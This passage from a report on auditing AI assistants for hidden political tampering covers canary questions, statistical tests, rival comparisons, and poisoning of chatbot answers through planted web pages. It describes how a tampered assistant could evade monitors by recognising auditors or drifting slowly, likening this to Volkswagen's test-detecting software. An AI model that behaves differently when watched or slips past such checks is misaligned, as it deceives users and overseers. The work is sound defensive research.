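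| Measure | What the auditor counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | How often the assistant picks Marsh | Changes of emphasis that leave the pick alone |
| Rating | Average score from a blind grader | Slant that the grader doesn't recognise |
| Names | How often each candidate appears | The difference between praise and criticism |
| Sources | Right-leaning minus left-leaning sources | A slanted summary of balanced sources |
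| Refusals | How often the assistant declines, by candidate | Slant in the answers it does give |

### What daily questioning found in 2024

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest published battery of canary questions, which ran from 23 July to 12 November 2024. The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, once plainly and 21 times with an addition such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning", for a total of 12,606 prompts. The campaign should not affect the answers to 158 of the questions, but the answers to the other 415 could change with the news. Another 32 questions, from standard tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, had nothing to do with the election. If the answers to those moved too, the cause was probably a general update.

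The researchers put most of the questions to 12 models nearly every day and the rest weekly. Eight of the models had no web access, one from Perplexity had built-in web search, and the other three were existing models that the researchers connected to Google Search. Kulp (2025) reports more than 16 million responses in total. The study cost $33,482 plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google, or about 0.3 cents per response.

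To compare such varied answers, software converted each one into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings got similar lists. If $u$ is one day's list and $\bar u$ is the average for that prompt over the whole period, the distance is

$$d = 1 - \frac{u\cdot \bar u}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert \bar u\rVert}$$

It is zero when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

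The distances showed gradual drifts and abrupt jumps. GPT-4o's jump on 2 October came when the name "GPT-4o" began to refer to a newer version. Several Claude and GPT models also jumped on 3 September, with no known explanation. Two competitors are unlikely to have made similar changes on the same day, and the researchers had switched to a different version of Perplexity's model at about that date, so an accidental change in their own software seems at least as likely. Auditors should log changes to their own equipment as carefully as changes the companies make.

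On 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to news-related questions changed abruptly, although it had no web access. When asked to predict Kamala Harris's favourability on 23 September, it wrote that its figures reflected "a net unfavorable rating". The next day it mentioned "the challenges she faces in public perception". The wording of a single answer is very weak evidence of a pro-Harris edit. The distance measure can't settle the matter either, because it gives the same score to an answer that moves towards Harris and one that moves equally far towards Trump.

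Some of the movement had ordinary causes. Answers varied even at a temperature of zero. The researchers also cut answers off after 128 tokens to save money, so an abrupt change in the web-connected GPT-4o's results in October may only mean that more answers were incomplete.

Stating the user's identity changed every model's answers to some extent. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the most sensitive and GPT-4 was mostly the least, while GPT-4o reacted strongly to party affiliation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the healthcare debate to a self-declared Democrat and a self-declared Republican with similar facts but different order and emphasis. It began with access and affordability for the Democrat, and with less government involvement and lower costs for the Republican.

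The study also tried to infer opinions that models wouldn't state. Many refused to predict the winner, so the researchers asked how all voters, and each candidate's voters (including Biden's), would answer exit-poll questions. With only Harris and Trump, for example, a model's estimates would imply a tie if they were 60% for all voters, 80% for Harris's and 40% for Trump's. The method worked badly because the predictions contradicted one another. GPT-4o's estimate of the share of voters who were optimistic about the next generation's life was lower for all voters than for any candidate's supporters.

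All of these models came out before July 2024 and have since been replaced. The researchers also used APIs instead of the consumer apps, partly because the apps limited the number of questions and personalised their answers. So the study is now more useful as a design to copy than as evidence about current assistants.

### Tracking around the 2026 midterms

Several projects asked similar sets of questions in 2026. Hagar took his from the LLM Election Observatory, which was collecting answers that September to questions much like those of Cen and colleagues. Voting Monitor had gathered 274,931 answers by the start of November, and Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026) covers two months of answers about six Senate races.

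Voting Monitor compared the chatbots' picks with opinion polls. In Ohio's Senate race, the polls had the Democrat ahead by 4.6 points, and the chatbots picked him by 23. In Maine, the polls had the Democrat ahead by 0.7 points, and the chatbots favoured the Republican by 12. These gaps alone are not evidence of slant, because a chatbot that correctly matches candidates to a voter's stated priorities will produce whatever margin the mix of priorities implies. Doubling the number of questions about limiting oil drilling, for example, would presumably help the Democrats. A sudden change in the gap while the questions and polls stayed the same would be much stronger evidence.

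Vasilyev's experiment was smaller but used the consumer apps. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October, he asked five chatbot set-ups to score 40 actions by the last four US administrations. The set-ups were Mistral's assistant, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort. The actions were months or years old, so the day's news should hardly have affected the scores.

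He found three changes in the services. Mistral's scores became milder on the day its interface changed, and stayed that way. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments and gave a later training cutoff than usual. Claude Opus 5 was unusually neutral on five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September. It gave a score of zero 8% of the time at one setting and 14% at the other, compared with no more than 2.5% on other days. This ended on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed, and nobody outside the company knows the cause.

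The Opus episode shows why it can be hard to tell which way answers have moved. The chatbots rated the Obama and Biden administrations positively on average and both Trump administrations negatively. When every score moves towards zero, Trump's average rises and the Democrats' averages fall. An auditor who tracked only the gap between the parties would report a shift towards Trump, even though the model had only become more hesitant. She could tell the two apart by checking Trump actions that the model had previously rated positively. Hesitation would lower those scores, while an edit made to help Trump would tend to raise them.

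Vasilyev, Nogueira and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude political questions every week for 36 weeks. They found a small drift to the right, often when a new model was released, and more hedging. Nobody has shown that any of the movements found in 2026 was covert tampering.

### How many answers the auditor needs

The auditor's 1,560 answers a month, for an 80% chance of noticing a rise in Marsh's share from 50% to 55%, come from a standard formula. With shares $p_1$ in March and $p_2$ in May, the number she needs in each month is

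$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from allowing a 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power. The numerator is $7.84 \times (0.25 + 0.2475)$, or about 3.9, and the denominator is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. Dividing gives about 1,560 answers. Detecting a shift half as large, 2.5 points, takes roughly four times as many answers, about 6,260.

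At the 2024 study's average cost, 1,560 answers would come to less than $5. Collecting them through a consumer app would take far more effort.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to one question are not. If a news story changes the answer to a question, all its repeats tend to change together. If $m$ answers to the same question have a correlation of $\rho$, the auditor needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many answers in total. Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. With 15 repeats, 104 questions give 1,560 answers, and even a correlation of 0.1 raises the total needed to about 3,740, so new questions add more information than extra repeats of old ones.

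#### Two hundred topics at once

An auditor who doesn't know what a tamperer wants may track 200 topics. If she tests each one separately at the 5% level, she will get about ten false alarms every round ($200 \times 0.05$) even if the assistant is unaltered. A journalist who wanted a scandal could publish one of the ten and leave out the other 199 tests.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 200 tests, a topic is flagged only if a result so extreme would occur by chance less than once in 4,000 tests (0.05/200 = 0.00025), which keeps the probability of any false alarm in the round to at most 5%. The 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.66, so each topic needs about 4,040 answers a month instead of 1,560.

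Hagar used Holm's correction, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni's. It ranks the results from most to least surprising, tests the first against 0.05/200, the second against 0.05/199 and so on, and stops at the first result that fails. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant results.

A third method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, keeps the expected share of false alarms among the topics the auditor flags to no more than 5%. She ranks the probabilities (called p-values) from smallest to largest, finds the last rank $k$ whose value is no more than $0.05 \times k/200$, and flags every topic up to that rank. If the tenth value is 0.002, she flags that topic, because the limit at rank ten is 0.0025. The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to tend to err together in the same direction. This method suits a search for leads, but a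 public accusation needs the stricter standard.

She can also ask the flagged topics again. If ten of the flags are false alarms, a second test at the 5% level with new answers would flag only about 0.5 of them again on average. If each test has 80% power, both would detect a real shift about 64% of the time. Retesting doesn't rule out shifts caused by real news, since these will also appear in the new answers.

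If the tamperer has tilted answers on all 200 topics by five points, a single combined score detects it better than separate scores for each topic, and needs only about eight answers per topic. If the tamperer has tilted just one topic, the combined score moves by a fortieth of a point and the auditor will miss the change. She should therefore compute both the combined score and the separate scores, and decide on the tests before looking at the answers. After noticing the five unusual days for Opus 5, Vasilyev rightly compared all the days before Opus 5.5's release with all the days from it onwards. Testing the five days against the rest would have been unfair, because he had picked them for being unusual. In the comparison he used, 11 of the 12 measures he checked still differed at the 5% level.

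A set of canary questions covers only the subjects its author thought of. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) partly automate the search for other changes in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers, one from the original system and one from the altered system, and proposes a description of how the systems differ. A second model then scores new answers against that description without being told which system wrote them, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method filters the results to limit false discoveries.

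The researchers tested this by giving a Gemini model an extra instruction to adopt one of 36 personas. They identified the persona in every run by asking questions on other subjects. But a persona affects most of what a model writes, while an instruction about Marsh would leave most answers unchanged, so the questions would still have to include politics.

### Watching continuously by betting

The sample-size formula assumes that the auditor picks a date, collects her answers and tests once. During a campaign she would rather check every day and stop as soon as she has enough evidence. But repeating an ordinary test every day lets false alarms build up, just as testing many topics does. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a test that works like gambling.

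In a simple version, the auditor starts with $1 and knows that an unaltered assistant favours Marsh in half of its answers. Before each new answer, she bets 10% of her money at even odds that it will favour Marsh. Her wealth is multiplied by 1.1 if it does and by 0.9 if it doesn't. If the true share is 50%, these multipliers average exactly 1, so she can't expect to profit however long she plays. By Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20. She can therefore check her wealth after every answer and sound the alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole campaign.

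If the share has risen to 55%, her money grows by about 0.5% per answer and reaches $20 after roughly 600 answers. For the crude version, with a share of 70%, the best stake is 40% of her wealth, and she needs only about 36 answers. These figures are optimistic because they assume she knows the original share exactly and has guessed the best stake.

The real test needs neither assumption. For each prompt, a scoring program gives the old system's answer a score $b$ and the new system's answer a score $b'$, both between 0 and 1. A small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier rounds, learns which scores have become more or less common and places the bet. The auditor's wealth $W$ changes from one round to the next by

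$$W_t = W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, the amount of drift she is willing to ignore. If the systems differ by no more than $\varepsilon$ on the test's own measure of distance, the top line averages at most $1+\varepsilon$. That is never more than $e^{\varepsilon}$, so small drift gives her no expected profit.

Richter and colleagues retrained three open models to remove their safety behaviour, then tried the test on them, with a program scoring how toxic each answer was. With its tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 answers, the test caught almost 80% of even the least altered versions, and false alarms stayed below 5%. In a second trial, they retrained one of the models on ordinary tasks. The test still caught the changes when its tolerance was set to the difference that ordinary sampling settings make.

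If an auditor sets the tolerance to ignore the movement that past routine updates caused, a patient tamperer could stay within it by moving the answers a little every month. She should keep comparing new answers with those from March, not last month's, so that small changes add up. Each round also uses up an answer from the old system, which she can no longer query, so she has to store thousands at the start. The researchers warn that the test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors.

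### Disputed standards, biased graders and leaked questions

People and AI companies disagree about what a neutral answer is. According to Metaxa and Engler, Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness", OpenAI for objectivity and Meta for an assistant that can explain both sides. Metaxa and Engler doubt that neutrality is always good for the public, and cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots before Sweden's election and found that their output tended towards the position of the Social Democrats, the largest party. An auditor could call that a left-wing bias or a reflection of Swedish opinion.

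Measuring change avoids most of this argument. An auditor who reports that answers moved five points towards Marsh between March and May doesn't have to say where they should have been. But if someone tampered with the assistant before her first round of questions, she has no untampered answers to compare against and must defend a standard. Her best option is to publish several standards in advance, such as equal treatment, polls and expert ratings of the candidates' records, and check whether the answers look skewed under all of them.

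AI graders bring biases of their own. Vasilyev cites findings that they favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and text like their own. Using graders from two companies helps, as does hiding the date and the name of the assistant. The auditor can also measure a grader's preference by swapping the candidates' names in an answer and having it graded again. If the answer's real slant is $s$ and the grader adds a bias $g$ towards Marsh, the two scores are

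$$x_1 = g + s, \qquad x_2 = g - s$$

Half their difference is the slant, and half their sum is the bias. This works best with little-known candidates, because a grader may notice that a swapped answer about a famous candidate is false.

Grading errors also weaken the test even when they favour neither side. If the grader misreads one answer in ten in each direction, a real shift of five points looks like four, and the auditor needs about 2,440 answers a month instead of 1,560. Pope and colleagues checked one of their AI judges against people and found that it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The grader must also stay the same, since an unannounced update to it could look like a shift in the answers. The simplest protection is to store all the answers and grade March's and May's together, in random order.

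Finally, a company can learn the questions, as it can with change tests. Cen and colleagues published theirs, and even a private set reaches the company as soon as the auditor uses it. She can limit the exposure by spreading questions over many accounts where the rules allow, and by retiring each secret question after two rounds. To show that she didn't choose the questions after seeing the answers, she can publish a cryptographic hash of the list at the start. The hash is a short code that reveals nothing useful about a long list but would no longer match the list if she changed a word.

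She should also assign questions to the public and secret sets at random, so that any shift in the answers should be about the same in both, apart from chance. If answers to the secret questions shift towards Marsh while answers to the public ones do not, she has evidence of the tilt and a sign that someone has been giving the public questions special treatment.

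## Comparing the assistant with its rivals

If the assistant's answers to an auditor's canary questions move towards Marsh, the cause may be an edit or the news. Rival assistants can help her tell the two apart, because they answer questions about the same campaign and an edit to one company's assistant doesn't directly affect the others. She should ask them all the same questions at the same times and watch for changes in the gap between the assistant's answers and its rivals', which are much more informative than the size of the gap on any one day.

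### How far assistants differ anyway

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models the same political questions, on subjects such as the death penalty and taxes on the wealthy. The Post used the API, asked for answers of no more than 30 words, and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The percentages below come from Schorr (2026), *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model names from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

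| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Only right-leaning arguments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 gave one-sided left-leaning answers 73 percentage points more often than Gemini did, though nobody has shown that either company tampered with its model. The subtle pro-Marsh edit moves answers by five points, which would be undetectable among differences this large.

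The test itself may have caused some of the gap. A thirty-word answer leaves little room for both sides of an argument, and Anthropic said Claude generally has more space for context. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said the same of Gemini's few one-sided answers. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the Post asked every question five times and the shares stayed fairly stable, but the companies may have used different instructions.

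Models from the same company can also differ a lot. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). The models refused 14% of requests about five places that largely leave critics of the authorities alone, such as Britain and Chile, and 34% of requests about five that punish them, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% in the first group and 30% in the second, but Gemini 3 Flash, also from Google, refused nothing in either. Someone who had compared only Gemini 3 Pro with Grok 4 Fast, which also refused nothing, might have accused Google of protecting governments that punish their critics.

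The Board says it can't determine the cause. It suggests that the models may have absorbed biases from their training data and that companies may have weighed their legal risks, according to the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026). The type of request also mattered. When the Board asked for opinions on the same leaders and governments, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups.

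Assistants also differ in how often they get plain facts wrong. Shortly before the midterms, NPR reported that chatbots were giving voters incorrect information and recommending candidates (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the figures from a seven-chatbot study commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

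In one of these errors, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A tamperer who wanted to keep people from voting might plant that mistake, but an outdated web page could also cause it. Anthropic objected that the researchers did part of the work through the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers said they had compared the API with the web version and found similar answers.

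Error rates from separate studies are hard to compare. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots. That rate is far higher than 13.9%, but Forum AI used different questions. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) describes a test more useful for comparison, with 400 prompts for each of six companies' default consumer models. Repeating those prompts with the same assistants a few months later could show which one had changed more than the others.

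### Measuring a change in the gap

Suppose a news event goes well for Marsh. The share of favourable answers rises from 40% to 52% at the dominant assistant and from 41% to 49% at its rivals. The auditor subtracts one rise from the other:

$$(52-40)-(49-41)=12-8=4$$

She uses the rivals' eight-point change to estimate the effect of the news, which leaves four points to explain. Economists call this method difference in differences. Because it compares changes, the one-point gap at the start cancels out.

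The method assumes that without an edit, the dominant assistant would have moved by the same eight points as its rivals. She can't observe that directly, and it might be false for ordinary reasons. If an assistant searches the web for every political question, its answers will reflect the news more closely than those of an assistant that often answers from its training. The company might also have released a new model that week.

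She can test the assumption against her past results. If she has been asking the questions for a year, she can check how much the gap changed after earlier news events. If it often changed by four points when nobody suspected tampering, another four-point change would not be unusual.

Four points could also be chance. With 1,000 answers from each side in each period, chance alone would typically move the result by about three points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real four-point difference, she needs

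$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.98}{0.04^2}\approx 4{,}800$$

answers from each side in each period, where 0.98 is the sum of $p(1-p)$ over the four shares. A comparison of four shares is noisier than a comparison of two, so it takes about twice as many answers per sample to detect a shift of the same size.

More answers won't help if the rivals disagree with one another. Say there are four rivals, and their favourable shares rose by 5, 7, 9 and 11 points. The average is still eight, but a fifth assistant could easily have risen by 12 with no edit at all. If $k$ rivals' movements have a standard deviation of $s$, and such movements roughly follow a bell curve, the dominant assistant stands out at the 5% level only if it differs from their average by more than

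$$t\,s\sqrt{1+1/k}$$

where $t$ is 3.18 for four rivals. Here $s$ is about 2.6, so the threshold is about nine points, even if she has measured every movement perfectly. If the rivals had risen by 7.5, 8, 8 and 8.5 points, the threshold would be only about 1.5 and the extra four points would be strong evidence of something specific to the dominant assistant. She should therefore choose rivals that have reacted to past news much as the dominant assistant did.

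Grok is a real example of one assistant moving away from the others. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes political quizzes given to seven chatbots and concludes that only Grok had changed notably as politics in Washington shifted. The New York Times also traced Grok's political drift, using prompts published by the company that makes it.

An auditor can also change the gap between the assistant and its rivals by reporting bad answers before she has finished measuring. If she reports them to one company, its assistant may improve on those questions while its rivals stay the same. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) examined AI summaries in search engines. Its reporters shared some failed queries with Microsoft, and those queries then stopped producing a summary. An auditor should keep the failures to herself until she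 has finished measuring, or leave the reported questions out afterwards.

### Censorship in Chinese models

Comparing assistants at a single moment can reveal a policy if the policy is strong enough and the questions are well chosen. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals from July to September 2025, using content from Wikipedia articles. The model from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. These overall rates give no reason to suspect DeepSeek, but the refused topics listed for its model include freedom of speech in China, the persecution of intellectuals, and suffering under communist rule. The list for a set-up that imitated ChatGPT also contains Chinese topics, such as the one-child policy, so a list of topics alone doesn't prove a policy.

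*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares requests that are identical except for their political subject. If a model will help criticise one government but not another, the difficulty of the task can't explain the difference. The paper also found that Chinese models deflected, for example by sending the user to official channels, in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting only outright refusals would therefore underestimate the censorship.

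There is a good case that the omissions reflect a policy, because they suit one government, China's, which actively punishes criticism. The Oversight Board's requests would have been a poor way to detect that policy, because a Meta model showed a similar pattern. DeepSeek's R1 refused 4% of requests about the more permissive places and 30% about the restrictive ones, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%. To distinguish the two models, an investigator would need questions that the Chinese government has a position on and Meta has no reason to care about.

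### When all the assistants lean the same way

Comparison with rivals won't reveal a skew that they share, which could come from their training data. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes research published in Nature on how Chinese state-controlled media affect language models. The researchers asked several American models the same political questions in Chinese and English, then compared each model's answers across the two languages. Claude Opus's Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions than its English one 88.2% of the time, and GPT-4o's was 84% of the time. An auditor who compared only the Chinese answers might have found two competing companies' models in close agreement and concluded that nothing was wrong.

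The researchers couldn't retrain those models, so they tested the cause on Llama 2, which had seen little or no Chinese state media. After further training on 6,400 state-scripted news items, it gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. This is good evidence that such text can cause the skew, but not that it caused all of the skew in Claude or GPT-4o. The Associated Press reports that the researchers found no evidence of governments intentionally trying to influence chatbots this way, but expect governments to try.

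Models may also learn from one another's answers. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left on many subjects because xAI trained it on the same data as its rivals, or even on their outputs. This is a guess, but such copying would make tampering harder to detect. If an edit moves the dominant assistant five points towards Marsh, and its rivals later move two points the same way because they were trained on its answers, the gap falls to three. The auditor would then need answers from before the edit to see that all the models had moved.

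Shared data and copying also make agreement among assistants less reassuring than it looks. If the errors of four rivals have an average correlation of 0.6, the correction used for repeated answers to the same question makes their combined verdict only about as reliable as that of $4/(1+3\times 0.6)\approx 1.4$ independent assistants. The correlation presumably varies by subject. In the voting study that NPR covered, Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors, so the other five chatbots can't have shared most of them.

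Rivals that resemble the dominant assistant help an auditor measure a change in it, because they react to the news as it does. Similarity is a drawback when she checks whether an answer is right or even-handed, because she then needs rivals whose mistakes are unrelated. The same group is unlikely to be ideal for both tasks.

#### Planted web pages

The assistants can also read the same misleading pages. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote a blog post about winning a hot-dog-eating contest that never took place. According to *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (Phan Nay, 2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews then repeated that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. The claim was easy to plant because few other pages would have covered the subject. A well-reported election should be harder to distort, but campaigns can afford to publish many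 more pages. Phan Nay also describes an author who spent about $80 on a press release calling a book a bestseller. Hundreds of sites carried the release, and AI Overviews recommended the book.

In September, analysts at the ratings company NewsGuard gave seven chatbots election prompts involving 12 partisan websites that resemble local newspapers, six on each side, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the analysts' complaint that voters were getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". The prompts involved these sites, so the rate for ordinary election questions may be much lower. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem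 because it sells labels that rate news sources.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had been publishing much more often, so the gap may not be a sign of bias. A campaign for Marsh could exploit this by publishing more than Dunne's campaign.

ChatGPT cited these sites in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%, while the average for ChatGPT's six rivals was about 44%. These unequal rates are a problem for the difference-in-differences method. If Marsh's supporters flooded the web with friendly pages, the assistants cited them at these rates, and citing one raised the chance of a favourable answer by ten points, ChatGPT's favourable share would rise by 7.1 points and its rivals' by about 4.4. This would widen the gap by roughly 2.6 points, more than half of the four points in the earlier example, without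 anyone tampering with ChatGPT.

An investigator who asked the questions with web search turned off before the event can ask them that way again and compare the answers. Planted pages should have little effect on those answers, whereas an edit to the system prompt or the weights would probably still show. The effects of an edit to retrieval would also disappear with search off, so she should compare the pages the assistant cites with what ordinary search engines return. For voting rules, she can skip the rivals and check the answers against the election office's website.

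A government can produce a shared shift too. President Trump signed an executive order saying that chatbots must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and Schaul writes that the order made Democrats afraid AI would start tilting to the right. If every American company shifted its assistant by the same amount in response, the gaps between the assistants would not change. Foreign assistants might then make a better comparison, provided their own governments had no stake in the questions.

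### Rival companies as watchdogs

A rival AI company is in some ways the best-placed outsider to catch tampering. It has engineers who understand these systems, enough money to ask a dominant assistant millions of questions, and already has a commercial reason to test competing products. If Google could show that OpenAI had tilted ChatGPT towards Marsh, many users would probably move to Gemini. Google has caught a competitor before, when it planted nonsense queries to test Bing.

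The same incentive makes a rival's accusation suspect. A company can run hundreds of comparisons and publish only the one that embarrasses its competitor. It may also stay silent about real tampering, because a scandal could bring regulation to the whole industry or scrutiny to its own assistant. A rival is therefore most useful as a source of leads. Its accusation deserves much more weight if it publishes every question and answer, includes its own assistant in the same test, and lets someone else repeat the work. The Oversight Board's study is easier to trust because, although the Board exists to oversee Meta, it published its prompts and reported Llama 4 Maverick's 30% alongside the results for Meta's competitors.

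Companies can also test one another by agreement. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published the results that August. They looked mainly at problems such as flattery, false statements and willingness to help with misuse. A similar exchange could cover political slant. It would be much less useful for detecting deliberate tampering, since a company that knows which accounts belong to the testers can give them unaltered answers. The company can also end the arrangement when the results become inconvenient.

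A rival that tests the assistant without permission may be breaking a contract. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies they examined have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Only Cohere bans benchmarking explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them. OpenAI and Google run the assistants that Americans use most.

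In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause of this kind, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Journalists and academics have less to fear because they don't sell a competing assistant, and the many tests published in 2026 suggest that these clauses haven't stopped them. The clauses mostly deter rival companies, which have the most resources for testing. A rival could still test through ordinary consumer accounts, but it might hesitate to publish evidence collected in breach of contract.

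Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test AI services in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. Testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set period. The ban on commercial purposes would probably exclude rivals, though a rival could pass its suspicions to a university or newspaper to test. The timing of the notice matters more for detecting tampering, because a company notified in advance could undo it before testers asked their first question. The rule should therefore let testers finish collecting answers before they notify the company.

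## Tampering that only some users or questions would reveal

Most of the tests described so far send general questions through an API or from a new account. They can miss tampering aimed at a few people and a few subjects, because their questions would rarely trigger an altered answer.

Suppose someone alters an assistant's comparisons of Marsh and Dunne for 2% of users, and one question in 500 asks for such a comparison. The chance that a random question from a random user meets the edit is

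$$p = 0.02\times\frac{1}{500}=\frac{1}{25{,}000}$$

If the auditor sends $n$ such questions, she misses the edit every time with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one altered answer, she needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx 75{,}000$$

Her 75,000 answers would cost about $225, at the 2024 election study's average of 0.3 cents each. Recognising the altered answer is much harder than paying for it. About 150 of the answers would compare the candidates, and about 75 of those would favour Marsh even without tampering. Only about three of the 150 would come from affected users. Even if she asked only for comparisons, the subtle edit would raise the share of answers favouring Marsh by 0.1 percentage points, because 49 users in 50 get normal answers. Detecting that would take about 3.9 million answers in each month. Yet an edit limited to 2% of OpenAI's weekly users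 could still affect 24 million people.

The auditor does far better if she can guess part of the target:

| What she has guessed | Chance that one probe meets the edit | Probes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 25,000 | 75,000 |
| The affected users | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| The affected questions | 1 in 50 | 150 |
| Both | Certain | 1 |

These figures assume a different user for every probe. If all 75,000 questions come from one account, there is a 98% chance that the account is outside the affected group and never receives an altered answer. With about 150 accounts, there is a 95% chance that at least one is affected. If the edit affects only accounts with something new ones lack, such as months of conversations about politics, no number of new accounts will help.

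### How road tests caught Volkswagen

A system may also behave differently when someone tests it. In the best-known example, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that turned the full emissions controls on only during an official test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's explanation that the software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure.

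The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) and engineers at West Virginia University exposed the gap without looking for cheating. The ICCT had hired the engineers to find out, for European governments, whether diesel cars could be clean in real conditions. The engineers put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove the cars around San Diego, Los Angeles and San Francisco. One Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

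The road tests revealed the excess emissions but not their cause. The ICCT published the results in 2014 and told the regulators, who investigated further. In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of using illegal software. By then, the company had sold cars with that software for seven model years. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty.

An AI company that recognised auditors could likewise give them unaltered answers. An auditor can test for this much as the engineers did, by asking the same question in a setting that looks like a test and in one that looks like ordinary use, then comparing the answers. Her task will be harder than theirs, because no law sets a numerical limit on how far an answer may lean towards Marsh.

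### Accounts that differ in one trait

Auditors can test an answer engine under ordinary conditions with a sock-puppet audit. They create fake accounts that differ in only one trait, make them behave the same way, and compare the answers each account receives.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, did this on X with 1,120 accounts from 5 November 2024, the day of the US election, to 28 November. They wrote 14 personas, using census figures for traits such as age and education, and the Pew Research Center's classification of American voters for political outlook. They created 80 accounts for each persona. They kept the persona's details in 20 of these accounts, and in each of three other groups of 20 they changed one detail that X could see or infer: the declared birth date, the gender suggested by the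 display name, or the location of the IP address.

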